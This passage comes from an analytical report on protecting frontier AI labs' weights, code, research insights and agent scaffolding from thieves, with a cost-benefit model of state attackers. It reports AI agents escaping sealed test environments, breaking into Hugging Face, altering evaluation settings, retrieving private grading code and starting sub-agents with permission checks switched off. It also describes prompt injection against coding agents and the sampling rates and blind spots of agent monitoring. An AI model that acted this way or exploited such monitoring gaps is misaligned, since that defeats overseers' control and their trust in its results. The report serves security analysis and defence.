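| Approved devices only | Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems with weights | Code and data, if the rule extends to them |
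| Cloud storage restrictions | Nobody can save weights to storage outside the company's control | Large files, but not text that someone retypes or pastes |
| Hourly logins | A stolen session for a powerful account soon expires | Whatever that account can open |
| Separate networks | An intruder in a less sensitive system can't easily move to a more sensitive one | Code and data on their own network |
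| Central monitoring | Software searches the combined logs for unusual activity | Files, but not conversations |
| Approved locations only | Stolen credentials don't work from the attacker's own network | Any system under the same rule |

Readers can't tell how completely these controls apply, because in August Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six.

The controls against malware and stolen passwords help protect nearly everything a lab owns. The extra protection for weights comes mostly from traffic limits, storage restrictions and two-person approval, which help smaller assets the least. Two-person approval works for weights because hardly anyone needs to open them. An engineer may open source files dozens of times a day, and a colleague who had to approve each request would soon stop checking.

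Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's chip files, had permission to open them, so most of the ten controls would have treated him as a legitimate user. Monitoring might have detected his uploads, and storage restrictions might have blocked them if the restrictions had covered documents. But no control in the table would have stopped him from describing what he had read to a business partner.

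Methods for breaking encryption, a new kind of secret that is neither a model nor scaffolding, make this gap more serious. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. Such a method might fit in a short document, so a limit on terabytes transferred wouldn't protect it. A foreign intelligence service could use it to read messages it has already intercepted and stored. ynet reports that American officials did not consider the threat immediate or widespread.

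### Scaffolding as a way in

Scaffolding can also help a thief reach other assets. A coding agent inside a lab can read source files, run commands and often use the access of the employee who started it. Someone who gains control of the agent gets much of that access without stealing a password.

The usual method is prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one text, and can't reliably tell which parts come from its user. An attacker can put an instruction in a web page or a bug report and hope that an agent follows it. ekr (2026), in a draft paper on AI security policy, writes that nobody knows how to completely secure an agent that takes in material from third parties. For a coding agent, such material includes most of the software libraries it uses.

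An agent hijacked by prompt injection would get past several of Anthropic's controls, because it already runs on an approved device and network under an employee's login. Blocking unknown programs may not help, since the agent can do a great deal of damage with approved ones. It would still face the traffic limits, the separate networks and the second approver before it could take the weights. The source code it was supposed to be editing would have far less protection. Prompt injection is therefore a more direct threat to scaffolding, training tasks and written research than to weights.

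Anthropic argues that such attacks may be harder than they sound. According to ai.rud.is, the company points out that criminals already have a strong reason to hijack other people's agents, since doing so would give them free computing. No large operation of that kind has come to light. This is decent evidence against hijacking on a large scale, but it is less reassuring about a state targeting one particular lab, because a state could spend months preparing an attack that has to work only once.

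Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about another weakness, labs' own AI tools. In their example, Dr. Chen is allowed to see only a summary of another team's training recipe. If the lab gave her an AI assistant that could search every team's documents, she might get the recipe by asking for it, and so might anyone who took over her account. To keep its secrets separate, the lab would have to limit the assistant to the permissions of the person using it, which would also make it less useful.

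### Outside software and AI attackers

Agents and the tools around them rely heavily on free software written by other people. The attack on LiteLLM, which led to the Mercor breach, was one of several on such software in early 2026. *AISN 71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the attackers also planted backdoors on developers' computers. Google's threat researchers attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea. A backdoor on a developer's computer could be very useful against a lab, since the computer holds code and other systems already trust it.

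AI models can now attempt this kind of attack themselves. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with live internet access. According to ai.rud.is, models took action against real targets in ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to make it look as if someone had approved the change. The agent had picked the wrong project, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. Still, a model could let attackers try many times with little effort.

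Attackers are also getting faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A lab that takes a week to install a security update used to have plenty of time, but now may be exposed for most of that week.

This makes an SL3 rating less reassuring than it was in 2024, when RAND drew up the scale. RAND based its attacker classes on what people could do with a given amount of money, time and skill, and a small group with a strong model may be able to do more than its class suggests. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with an Anthropic model's help. They got past OpenAI's outer defences with far fewer resources than a state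 has. This doesn't show that three people could steal a frontier model, because getting the weights out of a company is much harder than getting in.

### When the lab's own agents are the intruders

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, exploited a flaw in their sealed-off test environment and got out, according to OpenAI's account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). They then broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the tests. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

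OpenAI's agents also reached systems inside the company. According to OpenAI, in an account Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Grading code is valuable because reliable graders are hard to build. The agents weren't working for a thief, but someone who had hijacked them might have been able to take the same route. This is the clearest known example of agents reaching a lab's private assets. Those assets were code and settings, so it is weak evidence about whether agents could also have reached the weights.

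An incident at Anthropic shows how scaffolding can go wrong without an attacker. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions in the agent's setup led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agents were doing.

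Anthropic learned of the problem only because the agent deleted jobs. If the agent had quietly copied files instead, no missing jobs would have revealed it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive computers.

### Would anyone notice?

Anthropic monitors its internal agents mainly by having other models review records of what the agents did. It reviews only a sample of most activity. For coding agents in common scaffolds, it samples 25% of the steps that could have a significant effect. For other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, the rate is 0.2%.

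The difference is large for a short attack. If an agent takes ten harmful steps and the system samples each one independently, the chance of sampling at least one is 94% at the higher rate (1 − 0.75^10) but only 2% at the lower rate (1 − 0.998^10). The reviewing model must then recognise the sampled step as harmful. In an early test on 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, a previous version of Anthropic's monitor caught 91%.

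False alarms are also a problem, because people can check only about 50 records a week. Anthropic uses a second filter that reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but according to thezvi, in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems.

An outside tester from METR spent three weeks looking for ways around the system and found several, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic has fixed some of the new ones. It admits there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but gives the details only in the unredacted report.

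Recent experience suggests that security problems can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a supplier had misconfigured a test environment. According to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar, the earliest took place in April and Anthropic did not find it for about three months. The company started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its search found 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access, according to thezvi.

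Three months would be more than enough time to steal a model, even at a speed so slow that copying a terabyte of weights takes nine days. The comparison is a little unfair, because the incidents happened in a supplier's test environment and Anthropic presumably monitors the systems that store its weights much more closely. But the same supplier might also hold a lab's private tests, and the lab would then rely first on the supplier's staff and software to protect them.

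While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It wrote in April that these errors did not pose significant risks at that model's level of ability, but that they reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

### Is it worth trying to stop a state?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has argued against the fatalistic view that stronger security is a waste of money because a determined state will get in whatever a lab does. RAND's scale provides one good reason to agree with him. A leading power can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but far fewer with a thousand people and a billion dollars. If a lab could stop OC4 operations, the state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to get in, and it might prefer another target.

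Raising a lab to SL4 would make it much harder for a gang or a dishonest employee to rob, even if an OC5 operation could still succeed. A slower theft also gives the lab more time to notice it, which matters a lot when the thief hopes to return for each new model.

One small example of stricter isolation already exists. Anthropic's February report says it offers a version of Claude on American government networks for classified work. Every user needs a security clearance and has to work from within an approved network. Those restrictions would make a public product useless, but a lab could place similar ones on an internal research model, since only its own staff use it. Anthropic also says it does not currently monitor how people use Claude on those networks, so isolation can reduce oversight.

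The harm to research could be greater. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta notes that such measures could slow the development of new models. A lab that adopts them alone might fall behind its rivals, which is a good argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require them of every lab. Rosen also wants the government to share classified information about threats, which no company can get by spending more.

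### What to protect first

A lab can reduce these costs by applying the strictest measures to only a few things. The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Lisa Thiergart co-leads, has worked on ranking a lab's assets by sensitivity. A sensible ranking would put some code above some weights. An old model's weights need little protection if anyone can download an equally good model for free. The software that coordinates a thousand research agents, or an unpublished way to break encryption, may need as much protection as the newest model.

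The ranking should also account for what each asset gives access to. An agent's source code may be worth little to a rival, but the running agent may hold credentials for systems that store much more valuable assets. A lab that treats both as low-priority "scaffolding" would be mistaken. Even if it published the code, as OpenAI does with Codex, it would still need to guard the running agent closely.

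By this standard, the weakest point is probably the everyday working environment, including developers' computers, internal agents and suppliers' systems. Weights are behind several extra barriers, and the main doubts are whether these would stop states, cloud companies or staff with legitimate access. Code, training tasks and written research have fewer barriers, and almost all the incidents described here happened in that everyday environment. Part of the reason may be that such incidents are easier to notice than a skilled theft of weights.

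Outsiders may soon get better evidence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor with real access could resolve Anthropic's dispute with the reviewers over its rating, if the audit covers the theft of weights and the company allows the results to be released. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

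## Does the answer depend on who is stealing?

An intruder on a developer's computer might find source code, training tasks and research notes. A criminal gang would have little use for most of this, while a rival lab might value the notes more than a copy of the model. A lab therefore needs some idea of who wants to steal from it before it can decide what to protect most.

### Five kinds of thief

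| Thief | What it wants | What it already has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | To use a strong model now, or make a quick sale | Hackers, stolen passwords, free models | A better model than the free ones |
| Commercial rival | To build a better model | Chips, engineers, a good model | Some methods, training tasks and graders |
| State with many chips | To use the best model and build the next | Everything a rival has, plus spies | Some methods, and the weights of unreleased models |
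| State with few chips | To use a strong model for spying or weapons | Spies and secret data | Weights |
| Insider with a grievance | To expose or hurt the employer, or to profit | Access to code and documents | A safe way to get material out |

Criminals can often get what they want from a stolen account. They might also be able to get research secrets cheaply. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner could be enough to get important insights from an American lab. But the criminals would then have to find a buyer who could train models and believed the secret was genuine.

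A commercial rival gains little from another company's weights if its own model is almost as good, and it can learn many of the methods legally by hiring people who know them. Chinese companies have a stronger reason than American ones to look for savings. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

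A state with few chips can still run a stolen model on a handful of servers, and it may get more out of the model than a gang would. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, note that governments can combine a model with assets its developer never had, such as classified data or undisclosed software flaws. They add that the gain is very hard to estimate because these assets are secret.

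An insider with a grievance values an asset by how much its loss would hurt the employer, and embarrassing emails might do that better than a model. An insider seeking lasting commercial harm could publish the weights or the research notes, and the notes would usually be easier to take. The insider also runs a greater personal risk than a foreign intelligence officer, because the police can arrest the insider.

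### A rule for choosing a target

The state with many chips has the hardest choice, because it can use everything a lab has. A simple rule helps to compare its options:

net gain = chance of success × value over the best substitute − cost

The best substitute is whatever the thief could get without stealing, such as a free model or the results of its own research. A thief who can download a model nearly as good as the frontier model gains only the difference in value by stealing, however valuable the frontier model may be.

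The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary. The table includes distillation because an attacker could spend the same money and staff on it instead of on theft.

| Asset or method | State that can train frontier models | State that can only run models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 | 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 |
| Insights | 0.5 × 40 − 4 = 16 | 0.5 × 2 − 4 = −3 |
| Distillation | 0.9 × 15 − 2 = 11.5 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
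| Scaffolding | 0.6 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.3 |

Both states would value the weights most if they could be sure of getting them. But the state that trains models does better by trying to steal insights, because it is five times as likely to succeed at that as at stealing the weights. The state that doesn't train models can do almost nothing with a training method, so the weights are its first target.

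Insights have only a fragile lead in the first column. Weights would come out ahead if the chance of stealing them were 22% instead of 10%, and RAND's experts disagreed by far more than that about how well a lab could resist a state.

The order also matters less for a thief that doesn't have to choose between targets. A state that can run several operations at once could try to steal everything with a positive score, so the table doesn't imply that such a state will leave a lab's weights alone.

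### When scaffolding would come first

In this example, ease of theft alone can't put scaffolding first, because even if stealing it were free and certain to succeed, the gain would be only 3. Its value over the free alternatives would have to be higher. For the state that trains models, that value would have to exceed 27.5, more than nine times the assumed figure. For the state that only runs them, it would have to exceed about 9.2.

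Public tests of coding agents don't suggest a difference close to ninefold. Private software for coordinating thousands of agents might make that much difference, but mainly for a state with enough chips to run them.

A thief with a budget of only one unit could also put scaffolding first, because every other option requires more. But if a free public scaffold is just as good, stealing the lab's would lose the thief half a unit.

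Goemans and colleagues cite a real attacker, a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025. The group wrote the scaffold itself but relied on an American company's model. This is only one case, but it suggests that the group found scaffolding easier to make than a model. Goemans and colleagues also note that scaffolds spread freely once people know the recipe.

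### How chip shortages change the target

Insights are worth much less in the second column because better methods multiply the computing power a thief already has. Halving the compute needed is equivalent to gaining 100,000 chips for a company that has 100,000, but only 100 for a company that has 100.

China can train strong models, so it belongs in the first column, but it has far fewer chips than the United States. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025.

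Smuggling makes these figures uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of the country's total, implying about 2 million overall. OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million.

China can't easily make up the difference itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough of the fast memory these chips need. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in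 Tennessee, the largest in the world.

A chip shortage like this makes stolen insights more attractive to a company that can already train good models. An American lab without a particular method can often compensate by buying more chips, but a Chinese lab may not be able to. The shortage also makes stolen weights more attractive, because the victim has already done the training on its own chips, although it limits how widely the thief can use the model.

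Recent events suggest that both chips and distillation matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on American labs' improved defences against distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres, could push the release into 2027.

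Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If computing power is its only constraint, a method that halved the amount needed would roughly restore the old pace. Moonshot would have a strong incentive to steal such a method, but it could also develop its own. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

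In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. The delay at Z.AI fits that description. But the company still released GLM-5.4 in November, so losing some access to American models did not stop its work.

### One hacking job or a thousand agents

The value of stolen weights also depends on how much the thief will use them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that weights are less worth stealing if the model needs a lot of compute for each task, because the thief still has to pay for that compute. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much compute on a task helps about as much as a training run five times as large (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

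The same rule can show when a free model is good enough. Suppose the free model was trained with a tenth of the compute used for the stolen model, and each copy of either model runs on sixteen chips. The free model would need about 27 times as much compute per task (10^(1/0.7)) to match the stolen one.

| Job | Cost with stolen weights | Cost with the free model |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for one day | $600 to $1,200 | $16,000 to $31,000 |
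| A thousand agents for a year | $4 million to $8 million | $110 million to $220 million |

For the one-day job, stolen weights would save a gang at most about $30,000, which hardly justifies breaking into a frontier lab. For the thousand agents, the weights would save more than $100 million a year.

Ord warns against relying too much on the formula. Extra computation helps most when the program can check its answers, and many techniques eventually stop improving results. A gang might therefore find that a free model fails at a difficult break-in no matter how long it runs. Ord's argument about theft also assumed that training runs would stop growing, but the most expensive run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did.

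### The theft in *AI 2027*

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2027. It forecasts theft of weights and secrets separately, using an adapted version of RAND's levels. To reach a given level for weights, a lab must have a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing them within two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of keeping the attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes from the past month.

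Dean expects secrets to be much harder to protect than weights, partly because stealing them takes "around a million times" less bandwidth. But the figures given, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion. In the scenario, about 20 of the 2,000 employees with broad access to the leading American lab's secrets are leaking them to China by December 2026. China then steals the weights of the lab's best model, Agent-2, in early 2027.

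Some of the forecasts can already be compared with events:

| Forecast | Due | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US lab reaches level 3 for weights | December 2026 | Reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
| China stays about six months behind | Until early 2027 | Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023 |
| China starts merging its AI companies into a national project | Mid-2026 | Moonshot and Z.AI are still rivals |
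| China steals a frontier model's weights | Early 2027 | No known theft |

Dean's forecast was mostly right about the level of security and the size of China's lag. Its biggest omission is distillation, which the American agencies say Chinese companies have used on a large scale since at least late 2024. Distillation gives those companies less reason to steal the weights of a model the public can use.

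The order of the thefts fits the net-gain rule. China steals the secrets while they are easy to get, and goes after the weights once the model can do research. Dean estimates that AI makes research 1.5 times as fast at the leading Chinese company in December 2026 and four times as fast in April 2027, after the theft of the weights. Ordinary progress would account for some of that increase. In the invented example, weights would become a better target than insights if a model like this raised the value of the weights from 100 to more than 210.

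Security specialists polled at a Berkeley workshop in November 2024 also expected a theft, though not necessarily so soon. Of the 27 who answered, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030. People who attend an AI security workshop may worry about this more than most.

Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a stolen superhuman AI researcher would erase America's lead, so labs should not push the frontier until they can stop state hackers. America's larger supply of chips makes that loss less certain. If automated researchers need chips in proportion to their number, the United States could run about seven times as many as China. But no American lab controls all of America's chips. If China pooled its own, it could match a single lab's supply, and a theft might then eliminate that lab's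 lead.

### What assets are worth together

Two assets are complements if they are worth more together than separately. A model's weights and architecture are an extreme case, because neither is much use without the other. A lab that reliably protects one denies the thief most of the value of both. The weights are the better one to protect, since far fewer people need access to them.

Weights and insights are probably complements too, at least for a state with many chips. With both, it could keep training the stolen model instead of starting from its own weaker one. Suppose the pair is worth 180, compared with 100 for the weights alone and 40 for the insights alone. A state that already had the insights would gain 140 from the weights, so trying to steal them would be worth 0.1 × 140 − 5 = 9 instead of 5. A state that already had the weights would gain 80 from the insights, so trying to steal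 those would be worth 36 instead of 16.

Banerjee thinks an attacker able to steal the weights has probably also taken many of the lab's secrets. If that were always true, the attempt on the weights would be worth 0.1 × 180 − 5 = 13.

Scaffolding is harder to classify. Goemans and colleagues argue that simple tools help less as models improve, but that complex systems of agents can help more. The Terminal-Bench results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 fit the first claim, since upgrading the model and scaffold together produced a smaller gain than the sum of the gains from upgrading each separately. If the second claim is right, software for coordinating large teams of agents would be most valuable to a thief who also had a frontier model and the chips to run many copies.

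These relationships affect what a lab achieves by protecting only one asset. If the lab cut the chance of losing its weights to 1%, trying to steal them would have a negative score for both states in the example (0.01 × 100 − 5 = −4). The state that can only run models would have to settle for distillation or scaffolding. The state that trains models would be barely affected, because insights were already its best target.

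Protecting only the insights would leave the weights exposed to both states. If the lab cut the chance of losing its insights from 50% to 10%, the state that trains models would no longer gain anything by trying to steal the insights (0.1 × 40 − 4 = 0). It would probably turn to distillation and might still try to steal the weights, but without the insights the weights would be worth 100 to it instead of 140.

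A lab that discovers a theft of its research notes should also strengthen the protection of its weights, even if the intruder never came near them, because the thief now has more to gain from stealing the weights.
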